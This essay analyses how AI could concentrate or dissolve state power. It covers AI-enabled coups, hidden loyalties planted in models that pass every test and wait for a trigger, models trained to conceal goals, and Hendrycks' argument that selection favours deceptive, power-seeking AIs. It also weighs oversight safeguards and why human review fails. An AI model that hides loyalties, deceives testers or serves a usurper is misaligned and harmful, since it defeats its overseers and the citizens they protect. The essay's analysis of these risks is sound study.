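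*Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval but can't be sure what it will want approved later. The elite therefore gains from keeping opinion close to evenly divided, because a little persuasion can then produce a majority either way. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves the public towards this division faster. With two competing elites, the result is less certain, and their rivalry can make opinion less divided. An AGI-controlled state with no organised opposition would have no such rivalry.

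Rulers with AI may also find repression more attractive. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which a government chooses among redistributing income, regulating automation and repressing protest. In the model, automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes more of the other worthwhile.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* each loss makes the next likelier and hardly anything pushes back. People in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička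 expects societies to split between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced, and thinks fear of what AI might do could cause upheaval before AI does it.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its strong labour rights and social insurance, may absorb lost jobs better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party could choose to slow or redirect AI. Disempowerment would then be neither global nor uniform, and people in one country could see where another had gone wrong.

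This objection gives good reason to doubt that the change would be smooth, but less reason to doubt the outcome, because resistance can be widespread and still lose. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against it. He complains, correctly, that Kulveit and colleagues simply assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. That assumption matters a great deal, since *p* in the earlier sum is the chance that resistance succeeds. People have a good chance if they resist while the state still employs human police and taxes human wages, but they may not if they wait another twenty years.

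### Votes, property and AI advisers

Many critics accept that wages will lose their importance but doubt that people would be powerless without them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and presents politics as the remedy for the kinds of disempowerment that redistribution can't fix. A legislature elected by people could tax AI firms at any rate it chose and write the citizens' share into the constitution.

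The reply is that laws need someone to carry them out. Qureshi, introducing an interview about concentrated power, describes a future in which law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes still formally exist but have little effect, because a small group no longer needs other people even for its largest projects. If an election commission consisted of AI agents that answered to the president, voters could cast their ballots and never learn the true count, and in an unregulated state they would have no court to turn to. Votes are therefore a real defence while a country is still handing government over to AI, but it is doubtful that they remain one afterwards.

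Property is a different kind of defence, because people can own things without working. Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and pass the money on to people. As customers, people with money would also decide which films, news and companions AI produced.

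But most people own very little capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that everybody is born with one brain and nobody can collect a thousand, whereas ownership of capital is highly concentrated and ownership of AI services even more so. An economy that pays owners instead of workers will therefore become more unequal unless governments intervene. A person who loses their savings today can still go to work, but a person who lives entirely on dividends or a state allowance depends on the state to keep honouring their claim to that income. Davidson answers part of this by pointing out that property has always depended on the state to enforce it. That is true, but until now the state has also depended on property owners and their employees.

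Davidson accepts most of what *Gradual Disempowerment* argues about states. His main disagreement is about who ends up with the power. If AI systems do what their makers intend, he sees no reason why the presidents and company heads who control them should lose power along with everyone else. They could ask a truthful AI whether their rivalry was about to ruin them, and they are few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which the technical side of alignment is solved but all humans still lose power.

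The history of the British monarchy supports both sides. HM Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that collected customs duties for medieval kings. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in the rates and can't spend the money. Formal authority can thus outlive real power by centuries, and a president who signs whatever the AI systems draft could end up with only formal authority too. But the kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Rulers have seldom lost that much power without a fight, which fits Davidson's view that a small elite would hold on to it.

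Whether the state answers to thirty people or to nobody makes little difference to most citizens, because it isn't responsive to them in any useful sense either way. The difference matters more for whether anyone could put things right later, because thirty people can change their minds, quarrel or die.

Davidson also questions the urgency, because a slow process gives people time to see what is going wrong and to use AI to fix it. He would rather see effort go into sudden dangers. Some of the responses, such as new taxes, could wait, but others couldn't. The haulage drivers had the most bargaining power in the year before the company replaced them, and they would have lost most of it by waiting until the harm was obvious.

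He is also hopeful about AI advisers. Few citizens can follow a budget or a 600-page bill, but lobbyists can. If every citizen had an AI that read the bill, explained whom it hurt and spoke for that citizen's interests, governments would find it harder to hide things. This could make an AI-run state more responsive than any existing one, provided the advisers were honest and independent of the government. But people might choose advisers that flatter them, and millions of separate advisers with separate clients may coordinate less well than one ministry. The larger difficulty is that advice doesn't give citizens leverage. Even if an adviser told the taxpayers in the second column of the table precisely how the government was cheating them, they could still withhold only 2.5 billion crowns.

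Citizens would have more to withhold if, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, states gave each of them a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. Suppose these keys covered 40 per cent of the computing that the AI firms in the example rely on, and that the firms' taxes fell in proportion when keys were switched off. If half the citizens switched off theirs for a year, the state would lose 0.4 × 0.5 × 80 billion, or 16 billion crowns. That is less than the 40 billion of the old tax revolt, but over six times what the state would lose without the keys. However, the government could seize the buildings that house the computers, and a citizen whose key stopped working would need a court to get access restored.

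### Coups without soldiers

The slow argument describes a change that takes many years and many small decisions, but a coup requires much less. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in barracks. Mature democracies have had hardly any successful coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be, so an officer who plans a coup can't count on being followed.

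Ordinary people have ended coups by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, while the elected government fled. Civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank would not pay out money on his orders, and a general strike shut down the city's transport, water and power. Kapp gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, elite KGB troops declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Refusal can also help the plotters, as when Germany's army leaders declined to fire on Kapp's troops in 1920. But anyone who wants to seize a country has to consider that thousands of people might refuse to cooperate.

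The number of people a plot needs matters as much as their courage. Suppose it needs 50 officers, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three officers, that chance rises to 86 per cent. Real officers influence one another, which is why plotters try to make success look inevitable, but a smaller plot is still safer for the plotters.

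Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. The most visible is to replace people with AI systems loyal to one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A country facing war might buy combat robots in a hurry, trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which comes first when the two conflict. If the president ordered the robots to surround parliament years later, some of them might treat the order as valid. A popular president might also insist that AI staff in the ministries give priority to presidential directives and only minimally check whether they are legal.

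Another way is to hide the loyalty. An AI system could behave perfectly in every test while secretly serving someone outside the chain of command. Forethought thinks the person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company whose research staff have been replaced by AI. That person could instruct the current model to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, which would build it into the next one. An army could then buy a model several generations later that still had the loyalty. When the report appeared in April 2025, researchers had already trained models to conceal goals, though Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover. Testers would face the same difficulty as with a disloyal system that waits for a signal they cannot fake, except that here a person has made the system disloyal on purpose.

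The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people might control AI far stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, and access within each project to narrow as executives restrict dangerous abilities and need fewer researchers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A president with sole access to such a workforce could hack an army's robots, find every gap in the constitution, or win elections by margins large enough to make the legislature irrelevant.

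Each of these routes can make the others easier. An executive with exclusive access to advanced AI is better placed to hide a loyalty in AI systems, and a leader can ask a private AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army. Aligning an AI with its user's wishes doesn't protect against this, since it would faithfully help a usurper too.

A dictator who seized power with AI would also keep it longer than one who led an ordinary coup. A general who takes power today depends on other officers, who can remove him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI systems aligned with a dictator's commands carried out the key functions of the state. He could then dismiss even the people who had helped him. His rule would persist in the way Finnveden and colleagues described in *AGI and Lock-in*, with his own wishes as the aims being preserved.

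### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought's safeguards are meant to give AI systems the reluctance that human staff already have. Companies and governments would write rules requiring AI to follow the law and forbidding it to help anyone plant hidden loyalties or get round security. Orders to AI weapons would pass through several officers, and no one person would command enough of the weapons to take over. Forethought also raises the idea of a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and of a remote off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgment.

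Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, training data and the code that produced it. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone could later check it for alterations. Armies would buy from several suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers use different AI systems to design their products. Otherwise, one tampered model could corrupt all the products. To prevent exclusive access, the report recommends sharing powerful strategic AI widely, or at least with legislators from all major parties, auditors and many employees. It also advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

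The rule about following the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the supreme court may each declare the other's orders illegal. If the AI systems defer to a committee that interprets the law, the committee can stage the coup. If they go by the text alone, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that nobody foresaw. If they use their own judgment, the outcome depends on how good that judgment is. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, but it recommends testing models on a very wide range of unlikely cases before any army relies on them.

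A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to cancel the safeguards first. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that many people who would accept power if it were handed to them wouldn't work for years to get it. Politicians who don't know which of them will be in a position to seize power also share an interest in making sure nobody can. These are sensible reasons to expect the safeguards to help in a working democracy. An unregulated state would have nobody to enforce the safeguards, so countries would have to adopt them before delegating the army and the ministries to AI.

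### Who holds the streets

In a coup, somebody has to arrest the ministers, guard the broadcasting centre and keep the electricity on, and language models can't do any of this by themselves. Forethought largely agrees. Its argument concerns AI much stronger than anything available in 2025, and three of its four military routes require an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. In the fourth, a company or an official secretly builds a private robot army, which takes factories, materials and a large technological lead. Forethought quotes a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about 18 dollars an hour to run and could fall below one dollar with mass production, but acknowledges that robots still need significant progress to match people at all physical tasks.

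The objection is weaker for two reasons. First, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, so a usurper might need to automate only a small part of the army if hacking or false orders could keep the rest out of the way. Second, a president who already commands the police can dismantle a democracy from within. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI investigators, a president could legally audit every opposition donor and prosecute every minor offence by a hostile newspaper. This requires no robots, and the AI could be less capable than a robot army would need.

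*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), in contrast, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states govern by threats and by appeals to loyalty, sacrifice and honour, none of which works on an AI agent. Hackers and hostile agents can attack the regime's AI systems from a distance, and automation leaves more citizens idle and with good reason to be angry. The argument about hacking is persuasive because copies of an AI system share its flaws. The argument about loyalty is weaker, since a dictator appeals to honour to overcome soldiers' other wishes, and a reliably obedient machine would have none. The ruler's security then depends on whether the machine is reliable, and a ruler who is wrong about that may be overthrown by whoever controls it. But this would hardly make the state more responsive to its citizens, who would have had no part in choosing the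 successor.

Both the drift and the coup become possible only after governments have replaced a large share of the people who could refuse to cooperate. A country can use a great deal of AI and still keep human tax inspectors, police and conscripts, so the danger depends on how much its government and army choose to delegate.

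## The argument that competition and oversight would limit what is delegated

Both lock-in and the loss of citizens' leverage require governments to hand most of their work to AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this will happen. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change society profoundly but over decades, and companies, courts and legislatures shape them along the way. On this view, an AGI-controlled state could arise only through thousands of separate decisions to delegate, and people would have good reasons to stop at many of them.

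Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, though some readers have taken the word "normal" to mean that they expect AI to stall. They deny only that capability by itself gives AI power. A system capable of running a central bank has no power over interest rates until someone connects it to the bank and lets it act. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a laboratory breakthrough.

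### Why institutions adopt slowly

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of a technology into four stages. Laboratories improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and organisations restructure around the new tool. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software engineering. He compares it to the electrification of factories, where owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator but kept the belts and gears, and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that power could now go wherever the work was, and to change the buildings, training and labour laws accordingly.

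A government has even more to reorganize. A ministry that has AI agents fill in its existing forms will save some clerical work. To save much more, it has to change who is authorized to sign which documents, and in many countries that requires an act of parliament.

Bad experiences also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. After an experience like this, a hospital will test the next tool for longer.

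Narayanan also separates capability from reliability. For example, two agents might each handle 70 per cent of licence applications correctly. One always succeeds with 70 of the 100 kinds of application and always fails with the other 30. The other fails unpredictably on 30 per cent of applications of every kind. An office can safely give the first agent its 70 kinds, but it can't leave the second alone with any. Narayanan's team found that the usual tests give both agents the same score. The team also measured reliability separately and found that, across models released over about two years, it rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply. Governing a country would require an agent to be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high and run without people. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have any two of these properties, but not all three.

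The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey from August 2024, which is old for this field, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The OECD group's more recent finding of near-universal adoption among its governments doesn't resolve the question, because it counts any use from drafting letters to deciding pensions.

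*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology whose effects are gradual at first need not keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity could not redesign the factory, but AGI as defined here could do nearly all the mental work of redesigning a ministry. That would shorten delays from planning and writing more than delays from passing laws and earning trust. Slow delegation also only postpones the outcome. A country that took 40 years to hand its government over to AGI would end up in the same place as one that took four, although its voters would have had about ten elections in which to reverse the decision.

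### Control without checking everything

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every decision would work. They expect that either the reviewer will approve decisions with little scrutiny, like the official with six minutes per ambulance contract, or the organisation will lose to a less careful rival. They prefer controls from other branches of engineering, and most of these need far less staff time.

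The health ministry could combine these safeguards to oversee its purchasing agent without anyone having to read all five bids every time. It gives the agent access only to the vehicle budget, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Payments leave the account only after ten days, so an official has time to cancel them. If a winning bid is 30 per cent below last year's price, the purchase halts automatically, much as stock exchanges pause trading when prices plunge. The agent refers uncertain cases to an official, and an auditor reviews its records twice a year.

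They also expect organisations to test a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones. An agent that took "buy as cheaply as possible" too literally would buy pens that don't write, and the organisation would not go on to let it buy ambulances. This works well against crude misunderstandings, but less well against faults that small jobs don't reveal. An agent could buy pens sensibly for years and still choose ambulances that break down in their third winter, because buying pens doesn't test whether it considers long-term reliability.

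Market forces are supposed to drive all this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, and regulation is supposed to fill the gaps. But the two authors don't claim this will happen by itself. In their guide, they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". In his keynote, Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI does what its makers intended. He thinks preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work.

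They have also become more open about the weaknesses of the institutions they rely on. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and against emergency powers over AI companies. Resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, and they admit that the American federal government is bad at this after decades of adding vetoes and procedures. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. This leaves a gap in the argument, because an agency too slow to reform itself may also be too slow to supervise its AI agents, and a minister who has lost faith in the agency has another reason to delegate to them.

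### Many services in place of one ruler

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone would want a single AI ruler and proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler gives the example of a superb AI translator, which might draw on psychology, history and chemistry but would not plan beyond finishing the text. Services that specialise in building other services would create new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

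In the health ministry, one service would write the ambulance specification and a second would search it for clauses that shut out a bidder. A third would forecast repair costs, and a fourth would match invoices to deliveries. None of them would have the goal of running the ambulance fleet, and the minister would choose among the options they produced.

Drexler thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic choices. A machine may have to act alone in tactical decisions where speed matters, such as shooting down a missile that will land in four minutes. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can equally well suggest it to leaders. If AI drafts a five-year defence plan in a minute and the cabinet takes two weeks to choose among the drafts, the delay is less than 1 per cent of the period the plan covers. Drexler also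 expects senior people to hold on to their authority, as they usually do.

The weak point is the cabinet's ability to choose well. If it can't judge the drafts, it will pick the one at the top of the list, and whoever writes the list will in effect govern. Drexler proposes that competing services check one another, and he argues that collusion among them is easy to disrupt. This works if the services differ. If all four services in the ministry run on copies of one model, they may all overlook the third winter because they share the same gap, as the five voting copies did. Drexler says that the services approach eases the problem of controlling AGI but doesn't solve it.

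Drexler allowed for agents as one kind of product among many, so his view is compatible with the agents companies have since built to work on open-ended tasks for hours. An agent with one job and a deadline is still close to a service. A more serious limitation is that bounded services would be as useful to a usurper as to a parliament. Drexler says in his preface that his approach makes the choices of AI systems a more tractable problem, and leaves open what people will choose to do with them.

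### Between a state too strong and one too weak

Competition and oversight both depend on a state that can enforce rules and a public that can restrain the state. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where the two are roughly in balance. They call the state a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's word for a state powerful enough to stop people fighting one another. A despotic Leviathan overpowers society, as in China after 1949, while an absent one cannot keep order or provide services, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Free countries are in the corridor between these extremes, where a capable state and a well-organised society keep growing to match each other.

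*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to estimate the strength of states and societies over time, and largely reproduced the categories in *The Narrow Corridor*. The United States ends up inside the corridor, with a strong state and a strong society, while both remain weak in the Congo. This is weak evidence for the book's account, since the models were very probably trained on the book.

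Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or make companies and private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern them. They attribute this pressure to three changes. Software takes over decisions that officials used to make at their own discretion. Within agencies, the discretion that caseworkers once had passes to the people who design the software. The ways citizens tell the state what they want, such as elections and consultations, also change.

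Suppose a tax office normally receives 50,000 appeals a year, and its 500 inspectors can each decide 100. Taxpayers then discover that AI will write a good appeal for free, and the office receives 2 million, which would take the inspectors 40 years to decide. If the office leaves them unanswered, people learn that they can avoid paying tax by disputing it, and the state drifts towards absence. If it lets an AI system with access to everyone's bank records decide them all, the state drifts towards excessive control.

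This makes slow adoption less reassuring. A government that delegates slowly while everyone else delegates fast gets weaker relative to the people it has to tax and regulate. Bullock and colleagues recommend robust technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes. In the tax office, AI might settle small appeals, a human panel might hear large ones and any that a taxpayer wanted to take further, and parliament might reset the threshold every year. That seems sensible, but the framework doesn't specify where the corridor's edges are, so the tax office can't use it to work out how many appeals would be too many to automate.

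### When competition slows delegation and when it speeds it up

Self-driving cars are the best evidence that careless companies lose out to careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Its owner later gave up on robotaxis. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits, but the outcome is still uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause success. Four companies are too few to prove this, but it is plausible because crashes happen in public and everyone knows whose car it was. However, much of the punishment came from a regulator, and Cruise might have carried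 on if nobody could have revoked its licence.

In other industries, competition rewarded carelessness for decades. American steamboat companies, meatpackers and mine owners cut corners on safety because the harm fell on passengers, customers and workers, who couldn't easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies stop competing this way once regulation makes them pay for the harm. They say this hasn't happened with social media. Researchers still dispute how much damage the feeds do, so no particular company can be charged for it. Meanwhile, TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

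Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, expects the harmful kind of competition to dominate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Darwin's reasoning to AI. Selection needs variation, a way to pass on traits, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that users don't want. Hendrycks fears that selection will favor the systems best at taking over human roles, gaining influence and, when it helps them, deceiving people.

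Delegation could spread through an industry even if no firm changed its policy. Suppose careful firms do 90 per cent of the business and grow by 5 per cent a year. Careless firms, which let AI agents decide everything, do the other 10 per cent and grow by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years the careless firms have 62 per cent of the business. Now suppose that disasters also destroy one eighth of the careless firms' business every year. Their growth falls to 1.2 × 7/8 = 1.05, or 5 per cent, and their share stays at 10 per cent. If disasters are any more frequent, their share shrinks towards zero. Competition therefore limits delegation only if failures are frequent, happen early and ruin the firms that caused them.

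Those harmed also have to be able to recognise the cause and go elsewhere, vote the culprit out or sue. The same technology can meet these conditions in one setting and fail them in another:

| Where AI makes the decisions | When the harm shows | Who can punish it | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | At once, on the street | Riders, courts, licensing bodies | Brake |
| Social media feeds | Over years, with the cause in dispute | Users, who would leave their friends behind | Spur |
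| A benefits office | After months, in claimants' homes | Voters, if they hear of it | Weak brake |
| An army | In a war or a coup | Nobody, until it is too late | Spur |

Most of government looks more like the lower half of the table. A claimant can't take her case to a rival benefits office, and a voter gets one vote every few years on everything the government has done. Ministers can also leave office before a fault appears. Suppose that delegating a ministry's work saves 50 million crowns a year from the start, but a hidden fault costs 600 million in the eighth year. The country loses 200 million overall, but a minister who leaves after four years can claim to have saved 200 million, and a successor has to answer to parliament for the loss.

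Liability could correct this by making the ministry pay for the expected harm before it happens. If victims could sue the ministry, and it had to insure itself against their claims, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least 75 million a year. Delegating would then lose the ministry at least 25 million in the first year, while the minister who chose it was still in office. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk from the fault and the victims have a court in which to sue.

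Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race each other in civilian uses of AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, where accidents did most of their damage at home and the public backlash held the industry back. The comparison is reasonable for hospitals and tax offices, provided the government suffers when its people do. They leave out military AI, which they say needs its own deeper analysis. That is a large omission when considering an AGI-controlled state, because rulers depend so much on human soldiers and because a rival's speed is most frightening in military uses.

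Hendrycks proposes restraining dangerous AI systems with an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that cooperate to control selfish ones. He acknowledges that the group could concentrate power, collude or fail all at once. If such a group were the only force able to control a country's other AI systems, the country would already be close to being an AGI-controlled state.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

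Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to make oversight compulsory. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

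An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and helping judges apply the law. The list also covers dispatching ambulances but, oddly, not buying them. The Act also exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 has yet to take effect for the uses in that annex. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments already in force moved the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the change was still a proposal, lists human oversight among the duties affected. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. The amendments also tightened the law by adding new bans, but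 the delay gives governments and companies 16 more months to form habits and build systems before the oversight duty applies to the uses in the annex.

Once Article 14 applies, it will require that a person be able to step in. It does not limit how many decisions one person may have to watch, so even the hurried ambulance official might satisfy its wording if he had a working stop button.

### What reviewers catch

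Human reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

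Rare errors are even harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and its reviewers' task becomes more like the second case.

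Some reviewers do better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had talked to the callers and could look at family records, so they could check the score against other information, which an official who sees only the agent's finished recommendation cannot do.

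Utah is trying a form of oversight that loosens with experience. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because the task is narrow, the stakes are modest, and trust in the system grows with its record.

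Physicians who check a system's treatment of 500 patients would notice frequent mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the system made a mistake with one patient in ten, they would almost certainly notice within the first 100. If it made a mistake with 0.2 per cent of patients, there would be a 37 per cent chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) that all 500 got the right treatment.

The weekly sample then has to find what the first stages missed. Suppose a system like this one spreads to 10,000 decisions a week, still with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, and reviewers check 50 decisions picked at random. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent, so the sample contains an error in only about 10 per cent of weeks. The median wait for the first one is seven weeks. By then the system has made about 140 errors, at 20 a week. The table also shows what happens if reviewers overlook 30 per cent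 of the errors in front of them, as Wolfe's volunteers did, or check more decisions:

| Decisions checked each week | Errors that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding one in a given week | Median wait | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 10% | 7 weeks | 140 |
| 50 | 70% | 7% | 10 weeks | 200 |
| 500 | All | 63% | 1 week | 20 |
| 1,500 | All | 95% | 1 week | 20 |

At six minutes a decision, checking 50 decisions a week takes five hours, while checking 1,500 takes 150 hours, or nearly four full-time staff. Whether those staff are worth paying for depends on how serious the errors are, since wrongly cutting 140 families off from benefits is a scandal, while giving 140 people the wrong acne cream is a nuisance.

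Small samples are much better at catching sudden breakdowns than low, steady error rates. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10 per cent, a sample of 50 decisions would have an over 99 per cent chance of containing at least one error, though the system would have made about 1,000 errors in that first week. A state that samples its agents' decisions would therefore probably notice a collapse quickly but could miss a small, steady injustice for months.

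Governments are short of staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, who spoke at a conference in October. He called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff and contractors for it. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges, careful risk analysis and continuous monitoring of the networks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour largely the same controls, but on the grounds that they work better. Rojas was responding to cuts, which can also remove the people who do the monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review, saying that if you give a gun to a child, you are still responsible for the consequences.

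The people affected by errors often notice them sooner than any reviewer. Suppose that one in ten people whom the system treats wrongly complains. With 20 errors a week, there is an 88 per cent chance of at least one justified complaint in the first week, compared with a 10 per cent chance that the sample of 50 includes an error. Complaints cost the state nothing to collect, but somebody has to identify the justified ones. They also won't reveal errors when people don't know that a decision was wrong or are too frightened to object.

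A complaint also needs to reach someone who can act on it. Courts and a royal commission eventually acted on complaints from Australians with false welfare debts, and prosecutors in Albania have investigated officials at the agency that built the government's AI "minister". In an unregulated state, the complaint would go back to the system that made the mistake.

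## The Flash Crash of 2010 and markets run by machines

Human review and complaints take time, so they offer little protection against machines that do damage in minutes. By 2010, trading firms had handed much of their buying and selling to computer programs that could act that fast. On Thursday 6 May that year, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies briefly fell by more than 1,000 points, and Fortune (2016) reported that this temporarily wiped out nearly 1 trillion dollars of market value. No news that afternoon explained the fall. The programs were far simpler than AGI and mostly followed fixed rules, which makes it easier to see how they affected one another.

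### Thirty-six minutes on a Thursday afternoon

The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, wrote it with staff of the SEC, which regulates share trading, and published their main findings that September.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, so selling it protects an owner of shares against a fall. Traders were already nervous that day, and buyers were scarcer than usual. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The firm had earlier taken more than five hours to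 sell as many contracts, using human traders as well as programs and taking account of price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. Other firms bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, largely to one another. In fourteen seconds just before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but together added only about 200 to their holdings. Meanwhile other buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

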